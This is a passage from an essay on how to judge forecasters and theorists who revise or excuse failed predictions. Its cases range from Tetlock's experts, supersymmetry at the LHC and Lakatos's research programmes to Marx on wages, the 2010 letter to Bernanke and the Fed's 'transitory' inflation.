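A first delay may need no excuse, because the forecaster's original probabilities already allowed for some delay. Beyond that, a critic can look at progress since the forecast. If self-driving taxis had 5% of the market in 2026, 10% in 2028 and 20% in 2030, the forecaster can reasonably say that the predicted growth is happening, but later than forecast. If their share reached 20% in 2027 and has stayed there, the forecaster needs to explain what will make it grow again.

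Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs argued that the project was too short to judge them. They said that particular events are hard to predict, but that irreversible trends are shaping the world and time would prove them right. But Collins reports that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies and expected different trends. If five experts with incompatible theories all say that time will prove them right, at least four are wrong. Any one of them might still be right, but saying so is not evidence for it.

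Whether a wrong date matters also depends on what people used the forecast for. If a forecaster said robots would learn to unload lorries in 2030 and they learned in 2036, the error may not matter to a historian of technology, but it matters a great deal to a warehouse owner who signed a ten-year lease in 2026 because of the forecast. The forecaster can claim to have been right about the direction of the technology, but has to admit that the owner received bad advice.

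### "Nobody could have predicted it"

In the 1998 study, the specialists who had been wrong agreed more strongly with the claim that forecasting is futile than with any other excuse in the table. Collins writes that in the longer project, too, forecasters who at first thought they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics by the end.

The excuse that an event was unpredictable can be checked against the confidence the forecaster stated beforehand. Someone who gave each of ten predictions a 90% chance expected about nine to come true. If the events were really coin tosses, that confidence was unjustified from the start, even if all ten had come true. Unpredictability explains the failed forecast, but it also means the forecaster was wrong to be so confident.

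This check needs a numerical probability. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context, so a forecast worded that way gives no clear confidence level to compare. The check also needs a written record, because memory is unreliable. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. They may have been sincere, and it is hard to persuade people that they have misremembered.

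A critic can also ask whether anybody else did better. In Tetlock's study, some of what happened was predictable, even though experts who had failed to predict it called it unpredictable. The experts chose among three possible outcomes for each question, and they barely beat a forecaster who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts, more sophisticated statistical models did much better, and foxes did better than hedgehogs.

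This excuse can be legitimate. Seismologists understand why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next one will strike, and someone could likewise understand South African politics without being able to forecast it. In that case, neither a failed forecast nor a successful one is a good test of their understanding, and they should be less confident in their next forecast. Someone who calls politics unpredictable in one interview and gives 90% odds on an election in the next is applying the excuse inconsistently.

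### Admitting the change

Some forecasters openly admit that they have changed their claim. An admission is useful when the forecaster quotes the old prediction, says that it failed, and gives the new one with the reason for the change and their new level of confidence. This is good evidence of honesty, because it helps critics and damages the forecaster's reputation. Not admitting a change is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since a forecaster who misremembers the original prediction won't realize that the claim has changed.

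An honest revision can still be an evasion. A forecaster could write, "I said 2030 and I was wrong. I now say 2035, and I'm as sure as ever." This forecaster has lost no confidence and given no reason to believe the new date. They could revise the date the same way in 2035 and again in 2040, admitting the error each time without learning from it. Admitting a change also doesn't show that the excuse for it is true. The taxi forecaster can be frank about having missed the date and still be wrong about the regulators.

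In December 1954, Charles Laughead, an American physician, gave an extreme example of standing by a failed forecast while waiting with a small group near Chicago for a flying saucer that had not arrived. He told a fellow member that they might have to admit to the press the next day that they were wrong, but said, "I still don't doubt it."

### *When Prophecy Fails*

The most famous case of people defending a failed prediction is that of Dorothy Martin and her followers. Martin had said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers first. When neither happened, she announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off, a changed-conditions excuse that nobody could check. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who had joined the group under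 cover, reported that its members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to challenge this account. The group had sought converts all along. A magazine published two of Laughead's letters about the prophecy in September and October 1954, and Riecken's own notes for 18 December, three days before the flood was due, mention "a great deal of proselytizing". The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman, and on 18 December she spent an hour and a half doing the same for an air force sergeant. *When Prophecy Fails*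 includes the salesman's visit in its description of a group that did little recruiting, but presents the sergeant's as an example of vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and went outside, where he pleaded for help and Laughead answered with his speech about not doubting. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. The group soon broke up. Kelly adds that researchers who later studied other failed prophecies generally didn't find the increase in recruiting that the book describes.

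Kelly's case is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, because the researchers' own notes record both. The claim that belief in the prophecy quickly died relies partly on what is missing from the record, such as any defence of it in 24 later volumes of Martin's teachings. Kelly also says that Martin recanted, but the evidence from 1955 is ambiguous. She told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin and Laughead both changed what the prophecy had meant without admitting that it had failed, which is the same kind of revision as counting a phone in a pocket as a computer embedded in clothing.

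## Judging a long series of revisions

Claims that last for decades collect many failed predictions and many excuses, and each excuse may look reasonable on its own. Lakatos thought this had happened to Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would get poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts with each other. Instead, living standards rose, the revolution came in Russia, Hungarians revolted in 1956, and China fell out with the Soviet Union. Marxists explained each of these failures, but Lakatos complained, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that they had "cooked up" the explanations after the event and that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact.

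Lakatos had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before the regime sent him to a prison camp, and he wanted a criterion that Soviet Marxism would fail, so he was not a neutral judge. But the complaint is a good one, and only the whole series of explanations could support it, because any one of them might have been right.

A series of revisions is better evidence of whether a line of research is failing than a single revision is. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all revisions lead to no confirmed prediction in a healthy line of research, and nine tenths in a failing one. One such unsuccessful revision is only 1.8 times as probable if the research is failing as if it is healthy. Six in a row are 1.8⁶, or about 34, times as probable if the revisions are independent. In practice, one bad assumption can spoil several revisions at once, so the true figure is usually lower.

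### What to record

For each revision, a critic should record the date, the direction of the change, any new predictions, and whether anything has confirmed them. The dates matter because the same theories and evidence can form a progressive series or a degenerating one, depending on which came first, as Lakatos points out in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*.

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so honest revisions should roughly cancel out over time. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is updating too slowly. The exception is evidence that can move an estimate in only one direction. A search that finds nothing can only raise the lowest mass a particle might have, and a missed date can only push a forecast later. In such cases, the critic has to compare how far the estimate has moved with what the forecaster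 originally allowed for.

The last thing to record is whether the claim still answers its original question. Lakatos's example of drift is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory. That project raised smaller problems, which raised still smaller ones. Carnap solved many of them and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of question if the new one was at least as interesting, but he objected that Carnap had come to work on problems that existed only because of his own earlier attempts.

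A forecaster could drift the same way. They might start by predicting that self-driving taxis will replace human drivers, then defend a forecast of how far the cars will travel between human interventions, and finish by arguing about what counts as an intervention. Each step follows sensibly from the last, so a critic needs to compare the latest version with the first. A critic who compares each version only with the one before it will probably miss the drift.

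### Meehl's "money in the bank"

Every theory runs into trouble, and whether one is worth defending depends on what it has already got right, according to Paul Meehl, a psychologist who had discussed these questions with Lakatos. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) argues that blaming an auxiliary assumption is worthwhile only if the theory "already has money in the bank" and shows no clear signs of degenerating. A theory builds up this credit through successful predictions that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. A weather theory that correctly predicts rain some time in April gets almost no credit. One that correctly names the five days on which it will rain gets a lot, and one that also gives the rainfall for each day gets more.

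Newton's theory had plenty of credit by 1846. Among other successes, astronomers had used it to correctly predict the return of Halley's comet. That credit justified Le Verrier in suspecting an unseen planet before questioning Newton's theory. In his calculation about the Moon, Dorling represents the same credit as a high initial probability for the theory.

A defence puts some of this credit at risk. Newton's theory gained credit when Galle found Neptune and lost some when astronomers failed to find Vulcan, so the next excuse for Mercury's orbit deserved more scepticism. Credit also belongs only to the particular claims that the successes tested. The success of Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing is no reason to trust what he wrote about clothing.

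Meehl proposed a rough score for a theory's record, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out. For each test,

score = (1 − error ÷ range) × (1 − width ÷ range).

The range covers all the values that seemed plausible beforehand. The width is how much of that range the prediction allowed, and the error is how far the result fell outside the allowed part. The theory's record is its average score over all the tests.

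The battery analyst predicted an average price below $60, and the result was $75. If prices from $40 to $140 had seemed plausible, the range is $100, the width is $20 and the error is $15, so the score is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. A cautious rival who said "below $90" was right, but scores only 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The score gives credit for a near miss without letting forecasters decide which of their misses were near. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of range. If someone decides afterwards that anything from $0 to $1,000 had been plausible, the two forecasts score 0.93 and 0.91, and the difference between them nearly disappears.

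### Waiting for the stars to shift

The Copernicans had to wait almost three centuries for anyone to detect the yearly shift of the nearer stars. Half of a star's total shift, its *parallax*, is in arcseconds

206,265 ÷ distance,

where the distance is in multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, measured positions to about one arcminute and saw no shift. The Copernicans said that the stars were too far away. Given Tycho's precision, that meant more than about 3,400 times as far as the Sun.

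Tycho had a good reason to doubt this. The brightest stars looked about two arcminutes wide to him, and a star that looked that wide from so far away would have to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit. Nobody knew then that the eye and the atmosphere make stars look wider than they are.

The excuse became more extreme as instruments improved. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley could have detected a parallax of about one arcsecond and found none, so the stars he watched had to be at least some 60 times further away than Tycho's limit. In 1838, Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax of about a third of an arcsecond for the star 61 Cygni, which put it around 660,000 times as far away as the Sun.

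The Copernicans had successes outside the search for parallax. A record of that search alone would make them seem to move the goalposts every time telescopes improved. Galileo saw the phases of Venus in 1610. Lakatos says the Copernicans had predicted these and Tycho's followers only explained them afterwards. This seems unfair to Tycho, since Venus circles the Sun in his system too and should show the same phases. The later successes are less open to dispute. Newton's mechanics explained why planets orbit a heavy Sun. Bradley, while looking for parallax, discovered that every star traces a small ellipse over the year because the Earth is moving across the incoming light. By the time Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, astronomers no longer needed the result to decide whether the Earth moves.

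The failed searches were also weak evidence. Mayo's *Heads I win, tails you lose?* illustrates this with the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted. Some of their photographs were badly blurred. If all of them had been, the astronomers would have found no bending, but this would have been only weak evidence against Einstein because they would probably have missed the bending even if it existed. Similarly, Tycho would have missed a third of an arcsecond every time he looked.

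### Waiting for supersymmetry

Supersymmetry is the proposal that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. These partners include the gluino (for the gluon, which carries the strong nuclear force), squarks (for quarks) and sleptons (for the electron and its relatives). Charginos and neutralinos are partners of the Higgs boson and of the particles that carry the other forces. Physicists give particle masses in GeV. A proton is about 1 GeV, the Higgs boson is 125 GeV, and 1,000 GeV make 1 TeV.

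Theorists proposed supersymmetry in the early 1970s and soon realised that it could solve a puzzle about the Higgs boson. Quantum effects ought to make the Higgs enormously heavy. According to *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures* (2026), it can have its observed low mass only if two quantities cancel to one part in 10³². In supersymmetry, each known particle has a partner whose effects cancel its own, so no such coincidence is needed. But this works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs. Physicists call a theory *natural* if it needs no very fine cancellation.

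Naturalness put an upper limit on the partners' masses, whereas nothing had limited how far away the stars could be. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice calculated how heavy the partners could be before the theory needed a cancellation finer than one part in ten. By their measure, the gluino should weigh less than about 400 GeV and the lightest chargino no more than about 100 GeV. In December 1994, *Naturalness and superpartner masses*, whose subtitle includes the words "when to give up", concluded that the simplest version of the theory would no longer be natural if the partners were beyond the reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which had not yet been built. The next year, *Challenging weak-scale supersymmetry at colliders* warned that any further rise in the lower limits on the partners' masses would begin to weaken a main reason for expecting them, and criticised the loose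 habit of saying that they must lie "at or below 1 TeV".

The LHC has found no supersymmetric particles. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reviews searches with CMS, one of the LHC's two largest detectors. In representative models, these searches exclude gluinos with masses up to 2.35 TeV and the top quark's partner up to 1.45 TeV. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (CMS Collaboration, November 2026) again reported no excess of events, and excluded charginos up to 1.12 TeV and sleptons up to 0.7 TeV.

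These limits depend on assumptions about the masses of other particles. *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025) notes that there is no limit on the gluino if the lightest neutralino is heavier than 1.55 TeV. Published squark limits, in turn, often assume that the gluino is too heavy to matter. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if the gluino is between one and three times as heavy as the squarks, the same data exclude squarks up to more than 2.4 TeV. So these assumptions can make a limit too strong or too weak.

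How bad is this for naturalness? The fineness of the cancellation grows roughly with the square of the partners' mass, so the 1988 figure for the gluino can be scaled up:

| Mass of the partners | Cancellation needed (rough) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 TeV | 1 part in 10 |
| 2.35 TeV | 1 part in 350 |
| 1,000 TeV | 1 part in 60 million |
| No supersymmetry | 1 part in 10³² |

Both sides can use this table. Sceptics can point out that one part in 350 is well past what Barbieri and Giudice counted as natural. A 2020 review of the field, *Midi-review*, reports growing scepticism for this reason. Defenders can reply that even very heavy partners would remove nearly all of the original problem.

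Defenders have also changed how they measure naturalness. The results depend strongly on the definition, and *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) cites recent work that puts the cancellation at around one part in ten for partners of the top quark at 2 to 5 TeV. It says there is "no cause for SUSY-enthusiasts to despair". The newer measure may well be better, but the record should show that the definition changed after the original limits had failed. In 2015, *Upper bounds on sparticle masses from naturalness* still asked what it would take to falsify the theory. It is worrying that this question was open 27 years after Barbieri and Giudice gave an answer.

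*The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) offers the most interesting defence. It argues that physicists arrived at about 1 TeV by asking at what mass they would begin to feel uncomfortable with the theory. To rule the theory out, they should have asked at what mass they would be sure it was wrong, and a reasonable answer might be 1,000 TeV. Finding supersymmetry at the LHC was therefore "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem".

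The distinction is sound and would have been very useful in 1994. But the new claim rules out nothing that the LHC could have found, because the LHC collides protons at up to 13.6 TeV and could never make a 1,000 TeV particle. And if the discovery was only a hope, anyone who was very confident of it was overconfident. Different people wrote these papers, and a field can shift its position without any one physicist contradicting themselves.

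Supersymmetry has some successes to its credit. If its partner particles are fairly light, the strengths of three of the fundamental forces meet at a single value when physicists extrapolate them to high energies, which would otherwise be quite a coincidence. The simplest version of the theory also required a Higgs boson lighter than about 135 GeV, and the one physicists found in 2012 is below that limit, though it is heavier than the 115 GeV that the older measure of naturalness allowed. But supersymmetry has had nothing like the Copernicans' run of successes during their wait. Its failed searches also count for more than Tycho's did, because the LHC would probably have seen a gluino of 400 GeV. The expectation of partners light enough to make the Higgs natural has been degenerating, in Lakatos's sense, for at least a decade. The LHC can't test whether partners exist at some much higher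 mass.

### The bets

Some physicists had made their expectations testable by betting on them. At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, they bet on whether the LHC would find a partner particle by 2010. The collider was late and then broke down, so in 2011 the side that was winning agreed to extend the deadline by five years, to 16 June 2016. Everyone was free to switch sides, but few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). That August, the 20 who had signed "yes" each owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100 to the 24 who had signed "no", according to Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016).

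The extension is a good example of a legitimate change of date because the test had hardly begun, the other side agreed, and the new deadline was exact. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, got a one-year extension for the same reason on a $1,000 bet with the theorist Garrett Lisi. According to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016), he conceded the same month.

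David Gross, another Nobel laureate, had lost a separate bet. He told the young physicists at the Copenhagen meeting, "Don't follow your elders." He also said he would go on believing in supersymmetry, though apparently not in its simplest form.

### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

Lakatos's test has itself failed in one case. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach used it to compare two research programmes on why groups of people differ in their average IQ scores, one explaining the differences by environment and the other by heredity. With Lakatos's active help, Urbach concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

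In 1987 James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that IQ scores had risen massively between generations. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity couldn't explain the difference. The environment could evidently produce very large gaps between groups. This reversed the standing of the two programmes, though it doesn't establish the cause of any particular gap between two groups alive at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method.

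Lakatos had made a similar guess himself. In a passage that *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes, he suggested that environmentalist theories of intelligence and "contemporary elementary particle physics" might turn out not to meet his criteria. In 1983, nine years after he died, physicists at CERN found the W and Z particles that the theory of the day had predicted.

Lakatos always said that a degenerating programme could recover, so neither case contradicts him. Urbach may have described the record up to 1974 correctly, but his verdict did not predict the next thirteen years well.

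### Feyerabend's dilemma

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that a rule for judging research programmes over the long run has practical force only if it comes with a time limit.

A limit of 30 years without a confirmed new prediction would have required the Copernicans to stop in 1573, 37 years before Galileo saw the phases of Venus. It might also have ended work on the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. By Lakatos's own account, that theory lagged behind its rival for decades, until in 1905 it explained why tiny particles suspended in water jiggle. A longer limit wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Feyerabend asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" But without a limit, the rule forbids nothing, because a defender can always say that the theory will recover later. Feyerabend called standards without a time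 limit a "verbal ornament".

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. His rule was for judging how a programme is doing, not for deciding whether to abandon it. He thought people could rationally stick with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, so long as they didn't deny its poor public record. They are playing a risky game, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". By this standard Gross behaved well in Copenhagen.

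But Lakatos didn't keep to his own distinction. In the same reply he says journal editors should refuse papers by people who defend degenerating programmes, and foundations should refuse them money. That is advice, and following it could have ended the environmental programme in 1974. If he drops the advice, Feyerabend's complaint applies again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the resulting position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone, and describes the problem as still open.

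Someone judging a forecast has an easier task than Lakatos had. They only have to decide how much to rely on an idea now, not whether other people may go on working on it. Their decision also sets a time limit. A warehouse owner with a ten-year lease needs to know whether robots will unload lorries within ten years. If the technology succeeds only in year thirty, the owner was still right not to count on it.

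Judging a long series of revisions is harder for funders, because their decisions affect which ideas get a chance to recover. A poor record might persuade them that a programme has only a 5% chance of recovering. That could still justify a small grant if success would matter a great deal, but hardly most of a field's budget. The record helps funders estimate the chance of recovery, but not the value of success or the cost of the funding.

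Using a record this way also assumes that programmes and people with good records tend to keep doing well. Lakatos admitted that his method needed an extra principle to connect success with truth, and he couldn't supply an argument for one. Researchers can at least test the assumption for forecasters, by checking whether those who did best in one period also do best in the next.

These judgments depend on an honest record of how the predictions turned out. Supersymmetry's record is hard to distort because the LHC teams publish their limits whether or not theorists like them. Forecasters mostly grade their own predictions, and they can do it as generously as Kurzweil did.

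## Trying the questions on economic predictions

Economists have better data for judging predictions than most forecasters do. Governments publish figures for wages, prices and jobs on a fixed schedule, so few people dispute that US inflation rose in 2021. The arguments are about what someone predicted and what would have happened if a government or central bank had acted differently.

### Marx on the future of workers

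In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the first failed prediction Lakatos held against Marxism was the "absolute impoverishment of the working class". Some defenders of Marx answer that he expected workers to get poorer only relative to capitalists.

Marx's own writings support both sides. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels wrote that the modern worker "sinks deeper and deeper below the conditions of existence of his own class" and becomes a pauper. A reader at the time would have taken that to mean that workers would become poorer in absolute terms. But in *Wage Labour and Capital*, published a year later, Marx allowed that wages could rise when capital grew quickly, though profits would rise faster. He wrote that a small house seems adequate until somebody builds a palace next to it. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he wrote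 that as capital accumulates the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse".

| Reading | Best text | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers get poorer | 1848 | A long rise in living standards | False |
| Workers fall behind capitalists | 1849 | A steady or rising share of income for workers | Depends on the country and period |
| Workers' lot gets worse whatever their pay | 1867 | Hard to say | Hard to say |

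The relative reading therefore dates from 1849, and nobody invented it to explain away rising wages. It could also be proved false, and Dorling wrote in 1982 that, as he understood the data, this prediction had failed too. Workers' share of income has since slipped in many rich countries. Defenders can cite that fall, though it began a century too late to match what Marx described.

Dorling thinks the absolute version of Marx's prediction is hard to rescue. Marx had to be almost certain that nothing would stop workers getting poorer, because otherwise he could not have predicted a revolution. He therefore had to consider the explanations his followers would later need very unlikely, such as that workers might gain power under capitalism, that employers might be kind, or that capitalists might read his book and change their behavior. Dorling says nearly all of Marx's rivals expected living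 standards to rise.

That last claim is too strong for 1848. Thomas Malthus had argued that population growth would hold wages near subsistence, and David Ricardo, the leading economist of the previous generation, largely agreed with him. But correcting this hardly helps Marx. Suppose Marx was 99% sure that nothing would interfere. If every rival expected rising living standards, Dorling's formula divides the odds on Marx's theory by 100. If only rivals with half the support expected them, it divides the odds by about 50, and if only rivals with a tenth of the support did, by about 11.

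The best-known excuse is the theory of imperialism. In Lenin's version, profits from the colonies paid for better wages for some workers at home. This can be checked, because it implies that workers in countries without colonies should have gained much less. Swedish wages rose quickly in the late nineteenth century, though Sweden had almost no colonies. A defender can reply that Sweden traded with countries that had them, but then it is hard to think of a country whose wages would count against the theory.

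Dorling also complained that modern Marxists had stopped talking about living standards and preferred to talk about "power", which they left undefined. The series therefore runs from wages to shares of income to something nobody can measure.

Someone who admits that the claim of 1848 failed and now defends only the claim of 1849 has made a legitimate revision. The later claim could still easily be proved wrong, and it has not had much success so far. Someone who says that Marx never predicted absolute impoverishment is evading the problem, because the *Manifesto* predicts it. The weakest point in this verdict is the choice of text, because the rule of taking the earliest full statement selects a political pamphlet. A defender could fairly object that Marx worked out his theory properly only in *Capital*.

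### The letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010 two dozen economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed planned to buy large amounts of bonds to bring down long-term interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, available from the Manhattan Institute, said the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". The signatories did not think the purchases would promote employment, and they worried about distorted financial markets. They gave no figure or date for the inflation.

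Readers took it as a warning of a large rise in inflation. The next day InvestmentNews' *Asness, economists look to sink QE2* (2010) reported that the group thought the Fed was risking "an inflation surge". No surge came. Consumer prices rose by 3.2% in 2011, 2.1% in 2012, 1.5% in 2013 and 1.6% in 2014. Jerome Powell, who became the Fed's chair in 2018, recalled in a speech that inflation around 2014 was "running persistently below 2 percent" (Powell (2021), in *Monetary Policy in the Time of COVID*).

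Bloomberg (2014) asked the signatories about the letter that October, and all nine who replied stood by it. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street rather than at the checkout. Richard Bove, a bank analyst, made a similar point about the prices of houses and bonds, which the consumer price index leaves out.

This changes what "inflation" meant in the letter. The signatories had listed distorted financial markets as a separate worry, so if inflation included share prices, they had given much the same warning twice. They also disagreed with the view "that inflation needs to be pushed higher", whose supporters meant consumer prices. Share prices had also been climbing for twenty months when the letter appeared, so on Grant's reading its warning had already come true.

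The historian Niall Ferguson, who told Bloomberg that his thoughts hadn't changed, had a better defence. "Note that word 'risk'," he wrote. "And note the absence of a date." He is right that four quiet years can't refute a claim about risk, but they are still evidence against it. Suppose a signatory had given a surge in inflation a 30% chance within four years, and the Fed had given it 5%. The lack of a surge was then 70% likely on the signatory's view and 95% likely on the Fed's, which reduces the odds that the signatory was right by about a quarter. Someone who had been 50% sure of the signatory's view should now be 42% sure.

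Others wanted more time. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said the Fed's policy would push core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, above 2%, but he didn't know when. Core consumer price inflation had been above 2% as recently as 2012, so his prediction ruled out almost nothing. He was candid about this, saying, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." Inflation surged in 2021, but the bond purchases that the letter was about had ended ten years earlier.

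The signatories committed themselves more firmly on employment, where they wrote "we do not think" instead of "risk". Unemployment fell from 9.8% to 6.1% in the four years after the letter. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, replied that the recovery was the slowest ever and that employment among people of working age was lower than at the end of the recession. Employment is a fair measure to use, since unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work. But neither Taylor's measure nor the fall in unemployment shows what employment would have been without the bond purchases.

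So the word "risk" is a fair defence against the charge that the letter was false, but a poor reason to remain as confident in it as before. Grant's redefinition is an evasion. It is hard to judge further because nobody recorded a probability. A signatory who privately put the chance of a surge at 6% had almost nothing to retract, though it would be strange to organise a public letter about so small a danger.

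### "Transitory" inflation

US inflation climbed in the spring of 2021 as the economy reopened after the first year of the pandemic. In its policy statement on 28 April, the Federal Reserve (2021) attributed the rise to "transitory factors", but didn't define "transitory" or say how long the rise might last. Powell was a little more specific with reporters that day, distinguishing "one-time price increases" from "persistently higher year-over-year inflation", according to Bloomberg's *Powell Waves Inflation Worries Away as Fed Holds Rates Near Zero* (2021). In July the Federal Reserve told Congress that some of the increases "should partially reverse".

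Powell's August speech was the fullest statement of the case. Prices had risen by 4.2% over the year to July, and he gave five reasons to think this would prove temporary:

- The increases came mostly from a narrow group of goods and services.
- Some of those prices, such as used cars, had begun to settle.
- Wages were not rising fast enough to push up prices.
- People still expected inflation of around 2% in the long run.
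- Global forces had held prices down for 25 years.

He also said that inflation spreading more broadly through the economy would count against him. He gave no date, but the Fed's policymakers did. Their median forecast that September put inflation for 2022 at 2.2%, and a survey of professional forecasters gave the same figure.

The October data counted against the prediction because inflation had risen and spread from goods to services, as Powell later acknowledged in *Review and Outlook* (2024). The Fed had already begun to hedge its wording. In its September statement it attributed inflation to "transitory factors", but by November it was citing factors "expected to be transitory", a phrase shown as deleted in Mortgage News Daily's marked-up copy of the December statement (2021). The minutes of the November meeting, summarised in ABA Banking Journal's *FOMC* (2021), recorded that inflation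 could take longer to subside than officials had thought.

On 30 November Powell appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Pat Toomey said that life is transitory, and asked how long inflation had to stay above target before the Fed changed its mind (NTD's *Powell Says It's Time to Retire Word 'Transitory' from Fed's Inflation Narrative*). Powell answered that many people took the word to mean short-lived, but the Fed tended to mean that inflation "won't leave a permanent mark". He thought it was time to retire the word (Fox Business' *Powell admits Fed got it wrong on inflation*), and the Fed dropped it from its December statement.

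In 2024 Powell explained the word differently. He and his colleagues had judged in 2021 that inflation would pass "fairly quickly without the need for a monetary policy response". That makes three meanings:

| "Transitory" means | What it rules out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | Inflation far above 2% in 2022 | It peaked at 7.1% in June 2022 |
| Needing no response | A need to raise interest rates | The Fed raised them by 5.25 points |
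| Leaving no permanent mark | High inflation that never ends | It was down to 2.5% by June 2024 |

The last meaning resembles what Powell had told reporters in April, so it wasn't entirely made up. But as Toomey's question shows, it has no time limit, and even ten years of high inflation would have been consistent with it. The forecasts of 2.2% and Powell's later account both indicate that the Fed had also meant something about time.

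Once inflation fell, some people claimed that "transitory" had been right after all. The economist James Galbraith wrote in November 2023 that the inflation of 2021–22 "proved transitory" (Galbraith (2023)). He also argued, in Project Syndicate's *Mainstream Economics' Medieval Inflation Medicine*, that no evidence showed the Fed's policy had much effect, since inflation had peaked in June 2022. The Fed had first raised rates only that March, and Powell had said that the main effect on inflation can take a year or more. This timing supports Galbraith's argument about the peak, but his argument is weaker for the two years of decline that followed.

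The best evidence on this comes from *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard. Bernanke had left the Fed by then, and Blanchard was among those who warned in 2021 that government spending would overheat the economy. They built a model in which wages, prices, and people's short-run and long-run expectations of inflation affect one another. They then used it to calculate how much inflation was caused by energy prices, food prices, shortages (using a measure of them), and the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker.

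Shortages were the main cause of inflation in the spring of 2021, and energy caused much of its rise in late 2021 and early 2022. The tight labour market, which Blanchard and others had worried about most, contributed little at first. In the model, a jump in energy or food prices raises inflation for about a quarter and then has little effect. The effect of a permanently tighter labour market keeps growing. An increase in vacancies typical of the pandemic years adds 0.7 points to inflation after six quarters and 1 point after twelve.

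This explains how the Fed could be partly right about the factors and wrong about inflation. Each shock was short-lived, but energy and food prices kept rising for much of the period, so new shocks replaced old ones. Bernanke and Blanchard concluded that policymakers were at first "more right than wrong" about the labour market, and that the critics might yet be partly vindicated as the labour market's effect on inflation grew.

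Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage", and they chose this measure after trying several others that explained inflation less well. There had been few shortages before the pandemic, so they had to include pandemic data when they estimated the price equation. Its close fit to pandemic inflation is therefore partly accommodation. The wage equation passed a harder test because they estimated it on earlier data.

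The economist Paul Krugman revised his view more openly than the Fed did. In early 2021 he had played down the danger of inflation from President Biden's $1.9 trillion rescue plan, and in July 2022 he called that "a very bad call" (Krugman (2022), in *I Was Wrong About Inflation*). He had expected households to save much of the money and states to spend their share slowly. Both seemed to have happened, so he concluded that something was wrong with his model of inflation, in which an overheated economy would raise inflation only a little. He admitted the error well but didn't finish the refinement, because he offered several possible repairs, including a steeper link between output and inflation when the economy runs hot, without committing to any of them.

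The verdict on the Fed is split. The Fed learned from the evidence when it dropped the word "transitory" and raised interest rates, and Powell had named some of that evidence in advance. But Powell was evasive when he told the Senate that "transitory" had never really been about time, and it is also evasive to use the fall in inflation after 2022 to vindicate the original claim. The middle row of the table is the weakest point, because if Bernanke and Blanchard are right that price shocks fade quickly, much of the inflation might have gone away without higher interest rates, and there is no way to test that.

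### Summers on unemployment

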